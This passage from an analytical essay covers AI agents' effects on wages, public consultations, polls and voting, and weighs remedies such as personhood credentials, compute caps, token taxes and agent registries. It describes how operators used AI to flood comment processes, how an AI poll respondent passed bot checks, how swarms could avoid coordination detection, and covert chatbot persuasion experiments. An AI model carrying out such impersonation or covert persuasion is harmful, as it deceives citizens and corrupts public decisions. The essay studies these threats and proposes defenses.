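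Real tasks can partly replace one another, so the swings would be smaller in practice. But Korinek and Suh find the same kind of threshold in a full economic model in *AGI Scenarios*. Below a certain level of automation, labor is scarce and wages stay high. Above it, wages drop to what an extra unit of capital would add, even though some tasks still need humans. In their scenarios, wages can keep rising forever if automation is slow enough and there is always more complex work for people to move into, but they collapse if people can do only a limited range of work and machines become able to do all of it.

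### Wages tied to the price of computing

What would a job pay if software could do everything? Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, gives an unusually exact answer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do all useful work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then settle at

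$$w = A \times \text{CEU}$$

Here CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work on the most demanding task that person can do. *A* is the value of what a unit of computing power could produce elsewhere. If replacing a surveyor for an hour would use computing power that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, the surveyor earns $30 an hour. The surveyor still earns $30 an hour when the economy is a hundred times larger, so workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

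Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably an example of the first and live theater of the second. In his model, computers eventually take on all the bottlenecks, alone or alongside people. They may never take over some supplementary jobs, but that would not make those jobs well paid. If actors became expensive enough, it would be worth spending the computing power to replace them, so the cost of that computing power limits their pay.

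Average wages still end up at least as high as before in this model. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, they would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient market, moving them can't raise total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as what they would produce inside it. This applies only to the average wage, and people whose skills are easy to reproduce can lose a great deal.

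How workers fare during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If it is plentiful and the only limit is what software can do, firms automate each task as soon as that becomes possible, and pay can drop suddenly. The shortage of computing power in 2026 may therefore have been protecting some jobs.

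### Could pay fall below the cost of living?

Restrepo's reassuring result assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone without AI also needs land, it has to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, but land is hard to expand.

If a fixed amount of land replaces capital in the wage formula, a hundredfold increase in workers would lower wages by 78 percent, and investment could not reverse the drop. Productivity would have to rise 4.6-fold to keep wages unchanged. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay could fall below the minimum a person needs to stay alive. This can happen because a copy needs only chips and power, not the food and housing that people need. Hanson reached the same conclusion about machines whose upkeep costs less than a person's.

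But productivity might well rise 4.6-fold. Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers workers' share of it. If that share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, wages halve if output rises tenfold but go up fivefold if output rises a hundredfold. Theory alone can't settle which is more likely. Trammell and Korinek also note in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that shortages of land or energy could eventually stop the growth.

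How wages change along the way may matter more to people alive now than where they finally settle. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) model robots as capital that replaces workers, alongside ordinary capital that doesn't. In the main version of their model, real wages fall in the short run and eventually rise, though that can take generations.

Low wages don't have to mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but living standards to rise sharply, because people also have income from sources such as investments. Their essay, *Life after work*, appeared on the blog of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In Hanson's model, people also get richer if they keep a constant share of the capital. But according to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of household wealth, so they would miss most of the gain unless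 governments redistributed it.

### Jobs that people want a person to do

Some customers may insist on a human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses "the relational sector" as a candidate for what will stay scarce. This sector might include therapists, teachers and musicians, since people are partly paying for the relationship.

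In Hanson's 2001 example, human labor has a weight of 0.25 in production. If machines replaced four-fifths of that labor, cutting its weight to 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with output again. Starting from a fifth of their old level, they would recover in a little over five years. Even a small, lasting preference for service by humans could therefore keep people well paid.

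Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers once there was enough computing power. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it "lacks the human touch". His argument is convincing for medicine but less so for a wedding or a football match, where people want humans to take part even if a machine could perform better. The disagreement is therefore over what share of people's spending goes to things they value because humans do them.

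These jobs would also have to take in people who lose other work. Li and Bye put the number of American knowledge workers at about 100 million, which leaves roughly 60 million people in other jobs. If 30 million knowledge workers moved into those jobs, the number of workers in them would rise by 50 percent. With fixed capital, the formula gives a 13 percent fall in pay, so agents would lower the wages of workers such as plumbers even without doing any of their work.

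Higher demand could offset the downward pressure on wages as displaced workers move into other occupations. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, American output is 32 percent higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent below what they would have been without AI. Employment shifts to other occupations, but wages there still grow faster than they would have without AI.

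### What the evidence showed by late 2026

In May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (TIME, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*). The strongest early support came from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The paper compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the gap. But young programmers were also looking for work after firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped.

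Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a similar pattern in résumés and job postings. Junior employment declined at American firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people rather than firing more. This kind of adjustment is easy to miss in unemployment figures because nobody loses a job, and it falls almost entirely on people who haven't started their careers.

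Other studies found very little effect on the labor market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had spread widely, but the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a percent or two. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that some of the change began before ChatGPT was released.

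These results are compatible. A country's averages can stay flat while one age group in a few occupations does badly, as Borjas argued about Miami. The shock was also still tiny. The 7 million digital workers that OpenAI could have run in 2025 equaled about 0.2 percent of the world's workforce, which would lower wages by less than a tenth of a percent under the formula. Finding no effect from a shock of that size is weak evidence about the effect of one a hundred times larger. All four studies also used data from 2025 or earlier, when most people were using chatbots that answered questions and left them to do the rest of the job.

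In a newer survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in August 2026, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 18 and 22 percent. This is direct evidence that AI is replacing some human work, but it doesn't show how much. Someone who used to send a contractor one translation a year counts the same as someone who has stopped hiring contractors. A coworker who no longer gets those tasks may also be doing others instead. Contractors are probably the most exposed, because a client can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone.

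### Is there enough work for the agents?

Chips may be able to run more agents than anyone wants to employ. The $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year implied by Li and Bye's projection is about a fifth to two-fifths of the roughly $13 trillion Americans earned in wages and salaries in 2025. Some of the money could come from payrolls. The rest would have to pay for work that nobody does today, such as checking every invoice a company receives instead of a sample.

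If customers spend only $1 trillion a year, as recent growth suggests, AI companies would have to cut prices by 62 to 81 percent to sell the same amount of computing. They could also use spare chips for research, but research can use only a limited number of copies at once.

The revenue estimate also gives a rough hourly cost for an agent. Dividing the revenue by the hours worked by the 7 to 34 million frontier agents that would generate it gives between $9 and $90, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. That is close to what people earn, so at current prices an agent saves an employer money mainly when it works faster than a person. But if the cost of a fixed level of AI performance keeps falling thirteenfold a year, the range would drop within a year to between $0.70 and $7, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

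Weak demand for agents would protect workers only if agents were bad at the work. If agents are good at it but there are too many of them, their owners will keep cutting prices as long as the revenue covers the electricity. That would hurt investors, but people who sell the same work by the hour would have to compete with the lower price.

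## What happens to voting and representation when actors can be copied?

An extra voter counts whether or not anyone wants one, whereas extra workers lower pay only if employers hire them. If an electorate doubles, each person's share of the decision halves. Numbers also matter, less formally, in petitions, public comments and online ratings, where officials and shoppers take a large count as a sign that many people agree. Counting works tolerably well among humans because nobody can raise new voters in time for the next election, and having one body and one birth certificate makes it hard for a person to be counted twice. Agents are cheap to make, and inspecting two copies of a model doesn't reveal whether they work for two people or for one.

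### One operator posing as many people

In a Sybil attack, one actor gains influence in a system by posing as many separate participants. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a computer network can't in practice prevent such attacks without a trusted authority that vouches for identities.

A computer on a network receives only messages from the other participants, so it can test whether they are distinct only by setting a task that uses up resources, such as solving a hard puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can solve a thousand puzzles and pass as a thousand participants. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent this, because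 an attacker with enough false members can use them to admit more. Preventing it requires what Douceur calls "extreme and unrealistic assumptions", such as that all participants have about the same resources.

An authority solves the problem only if it gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure this. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive.

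Suppose a city asks its residents whether to close a street to cars, and 10,000 people respond, 70 percent of them in favor. One opponent runs 20,000 agents, each of which responds under an invented name. The city may have a filter that catches 90 percent of false responses but rejects 5 percent of real ones.

| | In favor | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real responses only | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
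| With 20,000 agents | 7,000 | 23,000 | 23% |
| With 20,000 agents and the filter | 6,650 | 4,850 | 58% |
| With 40,000 agents and the filter | 6,650 | 6,850 | 49% |

The filter keeps the real majority ahead until the operator doubles the number of agents, and it excludes 500 real residents. At 90 seconds a comment, 21 copies could write all the comments in a day, so the operator doesn't need to run 20,000 at once. If the city instead accepted one response from each verified resident, the operator could add only one.

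People carried out crude versions of this attack before language models were available. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake, and that one college student had submitted more than 7 million. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that the methods were far more rudimentary than those AI now allows. Officials can group identical form letters and count them as one campaign, but agents can word every letter differently.

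A newer case is harder to interpret. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution authority voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items usually draw a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The authority contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the messages.

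Three out of five is alarming, but even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorized comments could be between about 15 and 95 percent. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted over half a million people, so genuine replies from 4 percent of them would account for the total. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, and the headline overstates what is known about the vote. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and almost 40 local governments opposed them.

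Opinion polls are also vulnerable because many recruit respondents online. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the close 2024 presidential election.

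### Can a crowd of AI personas change people's minds?

An operator can also use false participants to make a view look popular, in the hope that real people will adopt it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts. Each account keeps its own identity and memory, but they all pursue a shared goal, varying their tone and adapting to people's reactions with little human oversight. People tend to move toward what their peers seem to believe, so many apparently independent accounts expressing the same view could persuade them without any good argument. Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behavior too similar to be a coincidence, so a swarm could escape detection by making its accounts behave differently.

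Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about African countries, distinguishes fully autonomous swarms from simple botnets and from invented personas that people still largely direct. It concludes that the components of these swarms are emerging, but that no one has proven the swarms are widely used.

A 2025 experiment that many considered unethical provides evidence that AI personas can persuade people. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts, some with invented life stories, on a Reddit forum where users award points to those who change their minds. A draft reported that the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as people did, but the researchers didn't publish the study after the forum's users objected. Those users had come to hear opposing arguments, so they are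 unusually easy to persuade.

Reaching people is harder elsewhere. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI can remove the cost and speed limits of human-run campaigns, and that Russia also wanted to spread distrust. Their reply is reasonable, but adding accounts would change opinions only if the new ones reached people the first ones didn't.

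The best recent evidence on exposure comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it before an eight-week experiment. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued the point.

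The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the users had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 percent still never encountered it. If the whole effect fell on the other 60 percent, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

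This experiment gave each person one chatbot, so it didn't test whether a crowd of apparent strangers is more convincing. A swarm can also start discussions without waiting for a user to mention the economy. But people read for only so many hours a day, so if every campaign posts ten times as much, each gets about the same share of their attention as before. False comments in a consultation have no such limit, because they are counted whether or not they persuade anybody. Copies are therefore a more certain threat to head counts than to opinions, although even a small shift in opinion could decide a close election.

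### Proving to be one human without giving a name

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, a digital pass that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential after a check that involves the offline world, like appearing in person or showing a physical document.

In a typical design, the holder's phone keeps a secret number *s* that the issuer has certified. When the holder joins a website, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name:

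$$\text{pseudonym} = F(s, \text{site})$$

*F* is a function that nobody can practically run backward to find *s*. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the pseudonym came from some certified secret without revealing anything else. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can easily spot a second account or a return after a ban. On another site the person's pseudonym looks unrelated, and the sites can't link the two pseudonyms even if they cooperate with the issuer.

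The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises. It had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and 18 million by March 2026, according to *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026). That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population. At least ten countries have banned or investigated it over privacy and data concerns.

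World also lets a verified person register one or more agents, which can then show websites that a unique human is behind them. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that this works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports a version for banks. Snow illustrates the need for it with Moltbook, a social network for agents that gained 1.6 million registered agents within days, when nobody could say how many people were behind them.

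A credential can't show who is typing. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which proposes a scheme based on the European Union's digital identity wallets, acknowledges that a person may have handed the verified browser or app to a program. A head count can still be accurate when this happens. If the city accepts one response per resident, a resident who has an agent write it still gets only one. The count becomes inaccurate when people give their credentials to somebody else.

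Residents may sell their credentials cheaply. *Clear Human Web* cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25. If residents sold their credentials at that price, the operator could overturn the street consultation by buying just over 4,000 of them for about $100,000. Inventing 20,000 residents would cost perhaps $1,000 in computing. Credentials therefore make the attack much more expensive and turn it into the older problem of vote buying. Polling booths discourage vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted, but someone who buys a credential casts the vote personally.

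A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. A site that accepts five issuers may let one person open five accounts, since each issuer can check only its own list. Governments could refuse credentials to dissidents, and under the scheme in *Clear Human Web* a state could cut off a person's access by revoking the underlying identity. Adler and colleagues add that about 850 million people have no official identity document. These problems are serious for a public forum, but smaller for services that already check identity. Schmitz and colleagues want governments to build digital identity into their most exposed services so that offices can limit the number of requests per person, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

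None of this makes it possible to count agents themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proof of personhood relies on a human body or social ties, which agents lack, and that no current standard allows AI voters to be counted as distinct. It mentions requiring operators to put down a deposit for each agent as a substitute, but operators with more money would then have more influence.

### If copies had votes or a basic income

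Excluding fake humans is enough as long as only humans have claims. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen if some AI systems had morally important interests and society gave them the same entitlements as people. Whether any AI system will deserve this is disputed, but the argument about numbers applies to any group whose members can copy themselves and each have a claim.

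Suppose a government spends $3 trillion a year on a basic income for 250 million adults, or $12,000 each. Copies also qualify, and each costs $1,000 a year to run. Making another copy is profitable as long as the payment exceeds that cost. If *B* is the budget, *N* the number of claimants and *c* the running cost, copying stops only when

$$\frac{B}{N} = c$$

That happens at 3 billion claimants, who get $1,000 each. The 250 million humans together now receive about 8 percent of the budget, and few could live on their share. Paying according to need would leave them even worse off, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

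Votes are at least as vulnerable to copying. Suppose a country with 200 million human voters gives the vote to its first million AI copies. If the copies multiply 4.6-fold a year, as hardware capacity for agents recently did, they will be the majority in about three and a half years, less than a presidential term. They could then rewrite tax and property law. If agents vote as their owners tell them to, whoever can afford the most hardware will decide the election.

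Either copying has to be limited or entitlements can no longer be allotted per head. Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They argue that if people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris in a reactor, societies would soon restrict reproduction to keep welfare systems from going bankrupt.

One way to restrict copying would be a quota of permits. Another would be a bond, which would require anyone who makes a copy to first set aside enough money to support it. A bond would protect a basic income but not an election, because a rich party could pay for as many voters as it liked. A quota would protect both, but it would also limit copies that do useful work, and a country with a strict quota might lose business to one without.

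The alternative is to make the creator share a single vote with the copies. A person who makes 999 copies would then hold a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would add no voting power. This seems fair at first, when they all think alike, but less fair 20 years later, when the copies have led separate lives and still have a thousandth of a vote each, while any human child grows up to get a full one. The rule also gives no vote to agents like today's, because the companies that make them have none to share.

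Society could instead reserve votes and payments for humans. Nobody loses by this if AI systems have no morally important interests, but if they do, Shulman and Bostrom warn that it could resemble the doctrines of racial supremacy once used to justify oppression. A softer option is to build new minds that support human privileges, so that the AI majority protects the human minority. One objection is that designing someone's political opinions before they exist is manipulation. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and may as well choose ones with good results. But this would give enormous power to whoever trains the models, and if one update could change the majority's views overnight, human rights would depend on nobody ever issuing it.

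In *Questions about and Objections to* *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a critic notes that the original paper defines a "super-beneficiary" as one mind that gets more well-being out of resources than a human can, but then counts fast copying as a way to become one. A million ordinary minds may together outweigh a human without any of them being a super-beneficiary. The critic is right, but this doesn't affect the argument about votes, which requires only large numbers of ordinary minds.

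A deeper objection is that copies may not be countable. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes a later list of proposals by the same two philosophers as too anthropomorphic, because it adapts human rights to beings that may not fit the categories those rights depend on. An operator could start a million copies on the morning of an election and stop them that evening. A minimum voting age of 18 would prevent that, but it would seem arbitrary for a mind that is mature from its first minute. It would also only postpone the problem if the copies kept running.

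Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are less worried about the number of agents, although they expect hundreds of billions of them. They argue that institutions rest on roles. A courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. This is a good answer for courts, where extra lawyers don't add a second judge, but it doesn't help with elections, because the number of voters has no fixed limit. Some voting systems avoid the problem by not counting heads. Shareholders vote by the number of shares they own, so a shareholder who splits into a thousand copies gains no votes, but few people would want to use that system in national elections.

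### What the law says about AI as a person

Legislatures and courts that have faced the question have mostly refused to treat AI systems as persons. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying them legal personhood between 2022 and 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU's AI Act created no such status. American and British courts have ruled that an AI system can't be the inventor on a patent.

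Legal personhood wouldn't automatically bring a vote. Companies are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but they generally can't vote. Newark, Delaware, did let them vote in a 2018 referendum, and one property manager voted 31 times through separate companies. The town later changed its rules. Creating a company takes a form and a fee, which was already easy enough to let one person cast many votes.

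Some legal scholars want a limited form of personhood for agents so that courts have somebody to hold liable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity through which AI agents would do business. The agents would sign transactions with cryptographic keys, and a public registry would let a bank check the signatures and trace the owner. This infrastructure doesn't exist yet. If it did, a court could find out whose agent had broken a contract. But one owner might still have thousands of A-corps, so a town that gave each of them a vote would repeat Newark's mistake.

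## What could keep the number of agents within what institutions can bear?

Checking that each vote or comment comes from a real person does not limit how many agents that person runs. Several proposals would limit the number of agents or make it easier for institutions to handle. They target the computing power that agents need, the people who run them, the point where their work reaches an office, or the office itself. Most of their sponsors were trying to solve a different problem, such as superintelligence or falling tax revenue, so their effect on the number of agents is often incidental and sometimes zero.

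### Caps on computing power

Aguirre's plan for preventing superintelligence sets two hard limits. No AI output may use more than 10²⁷ operations, including those used to train the model, and no system may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the same two figures for Aguirre in its comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight set no thresholds, and one would ban training runs a thousand times smaller than Aguirre's 10²⁷ limit.

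Whether these limits restrict the number of agents depends on how regulators add up the computing. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the output. Copies that read one another's work therefore count together, and copies that never communicate count separately. If an agent needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as Karnofsky assumed, the speed limit allows a team of up to

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{14}} = 1\ \text{million}$$

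connected copies. But it allows any number of such teams, and any number of agents working alone. One agent writing complaints without a break would need about 300,000 years to get through 10²⁷ operations. So the caps would restrain the coordinated population that worried Karnofsky, but not copies that merely do what ordinary people do.

One table in Aguirre's essay applies the speed limit to "any model", which could mean all copies of a model together. That would be a much stricter rule. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run GPT-5 at 10²⁵ operations a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, which is over the limit. But a company could avoid such a rule by training several slightly different models.

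A cap on total computing would limit the number of agents more directly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes a cap on the total operations a researcher or company may use in a given period. A government could enforce it by allocating cloud computing centrally, or by requiring chips that count their own operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that a developer can evade a limit on the size of each cluster by spreading the work over several, unless somebody tracks total use over time. Both papers are about developing models, but the same tracking could be used to limit how much companies run them.

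Even under a worldwide freeze on computing power, the number of agents could keep growing, because software keeps getting more efficient. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If agents followed that trend, their number could grow tenfold in two and a half years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Aguirre suggests that an international agency could lower the cap as software improves. A freeze would still slow the growth in agents. Without one, hardware capacity would also keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and the tenfold rise would take less than a year.

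A more serious weakness is that a cap limits the wrong activities. A complaint takes perhaps 4,000 tokens, so one percent of the 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 produced in a day in 2025 would cover 47 million complaints. If computing power became scarce, people would probably cut back on long research projects well before they stopped sending complaints.

No such cap is close to becoming law. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and British guidance, and finds that all of them concern training and none imposes any duty for running a model. The technology is further along. Of the 20 tools Ansari rates for monitoring and controlling models in use, 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But the tools work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a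 capable state.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would let the people an agent affects decide how much it may run. Supporters and opponents contribute units of a special currency, and the chips run the agent only if supporters win by a sufficient margin. Each side's strength is the sum of the square roots of its members' contributions, squared, which favors broad support over wealth. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 units has a strength of only 36. The formula also strongly rewards fake identities. If the opponent posed as nine people contributing 4 units each, their strength would be 324, so the scheme depends on reliable proof that each contributor is a separate person. Voting also takes up people's attention, and nobody could vote on millions of agents. Chandra and colleagues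 intend the scheme for a single agent with a definable community, such as one that a town or a cooperative runs.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a token tax, which would charge AI companies a percentage of what they bill for running their models. Cloud providers would check the token counts and report what each company owes. The money would go to the country where customers use the tokens, so countries without data centers would also get a share. The tax is mainly meant to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI displaced workers.

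The tax would hardly reduce the number of agents. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year, and at that rate two weeks of falling costs would cancel out a 10 percent tax. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt tokens that one business uses to serve another, and that exemption could cover a large share of agents.

A government could instead charge a fixed amount per token, which would not shrink as prices fell. At one cent per thousand tokens, having an agent do an hour of a human programmer's work would cost an extra $1 to $10 on METR's figures, but a letter of complaint would cost only four cents more. Like a cap, the tax would heavily burden useful work that takes a lot of computing and barely reduce the number of letters. It would also miss people who run models on their own machines, a problem that Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved. A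 better argument for the tax is that it could pay for more clerks and judges. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion a year and half of it were exempt, a 10 percent tax on the rest would raise $50 billion.

### Making somebody answerable for each agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, like a license plate, that links it to a person or company. The identifier would also link any helpers the agent creates back to the original agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it for an investigation, as internet providers do with customers' details.

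Chan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could steal identifiers or use leaked records to pick out valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. They also note that safety certificates for agents could mislead people. The company TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

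*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes another proposal, by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, which is modeled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. The plan also includes a bond, a procedure for settling disputes and some protection from liability, so honest owners would have a reason to register.

*How to Count AIs* argues that voluntary registration would still leave large gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its owner, and a money launderer's customers may prefer not to know whom they are paying. The paper therefore proposes that the law require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, as banks must check their customers' identities. The registry could also list what each agent is allowed to do. If an agent were allowed to spend no more than $10,000, for example, any larger payment would fail automatically.

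Victims might trace some agents even without a registry. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests hidden markers, called canaries, that let an AI company find an agent's session in the company's records. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Markers based on meaning survived rewording, and owners who filtered them out made their agents worse at the task. But the method only works if a company has records to search, so it can't find an agent running on its owner's computer.

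Few of these ideas are law yet. The EU requires some high-risk AI systems to be registered, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent isn't automatically high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. China requires some generative AI services to file with regulators, and since September 2025 it has required providers to label AI-generated content in ways that identify the provider. These labels help trace a text to a company, but not to the customer whose agent sent it.

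The US standards agency NIST has an initiative on agent standards, and Singapore has published a governance framework for agents. Both are voluntary. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that frameworks like these suit agents that one company runs for itself, but are not enough for the open internet, where agents with different owners interact with no one in charge.

### How liability puts a price on numbers

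If operators have to pay for the harm their agents do, running many agents becomes expensive even without an official limit. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $1 million of damage, which averages $10 a year. An operator with 1,000 agents should expect to pay $10,000 a year, and one with a million agents $10 million. Another agent is worth running only if it earns at least $10 a year more than its other costs.

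The price is too low if operators can escape paying. If victims can trace only one harm in five, the price falls to $2. A company can't pay more than it owns, so one with a million agents and $100,000 in assets has at most 10 cents at stake per agent. Governments could require insurance, or a bond that grows with the number of agents, but then somebody would have to count the agents. Insurers might also be reluctant to cover many copies of one model, because a shared flaw could bring claims from all their customers at the same time.

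The type of liability also matters. Under Aguirre's safe harbor, makers of weaker agents would be liable only for faults. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that fault-based liability encourages care but does little to limit how much of an activity people do. A careful operator doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care, so it has no reason to count them when deciding whether to run another million copies. The safe harbor makes sense for Aguirre's purpose of steering companies away from more dangerous systems, but it removes a financial reason to limit the number of human-level agents, which are likely to be the most numerous.

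Liability also covers only wrongs, so it does nothing about a flood of lawful complaints.

### Fees, deposits and limits on submissions

An office can make submissions cost something again, wherever they come from. A flat fee is simple, but it discourages small claims with a good chance of success. Suppose a taxpayer spends $5 preparing a claim that has a 90 percent chance of recovering $15, so it is worth $13.50 on average. With a $10 fee, the taxpayer would lose $1.50 on average by filing. A $10 deposit that the office returns to winners would cost this taxpayer only $1 on average, so the claim would still be worth filing. Someone with a 3 percent chance of winning would lose $9.70 of the deposit on average. Deposits are therefore better than fees at separating strong claims from weak ones, though people still need $10 upfront.

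RadicalxChange, an organization that promotes new democratic tools, objects to both fees and caps in *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. It points out that these barriers don't distinguish a bot campaign from a constituent who has finally found the right words. Waiving the fee for people on low incomes answers part of this objection, if the office checks identities so that one person can't claim the waiver repeatedly.

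Websites can also limit how fast agents act. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents separate channels with generous limits and setting strict limits on pages meant for people, so that agents have a reason to use their own channels. If a computer worm spread among agents, a site could then close its agent channel without shutting out people. When Chan and colleagues wrote in early 2025, agents had another reason to use a separate channel, because they still struggled with ordinary web pages. They warned that this could soon change, and agents have since become about as good as people at using ordinary software.

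Limiting the number of submissions is the most direct remedy, but Naito argues that it can make each one longer. Applicants who may send only a few can still improve their chances by putting more into each, and AI lets them add pages with almost no effort. This prediction comes from a simplified model of how applicants behave, not from measurements, but the history of patents makes it plausible. When the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for applications with many claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charged for claims but effectively not for length, descriptions grew longer for two decades.

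Naito's solution is to measure several features at once. In a simple version for patents, an application's score is

$$S = \max(1, x_1) \times \max(1, x_2) \times \max(1, x_3)$$

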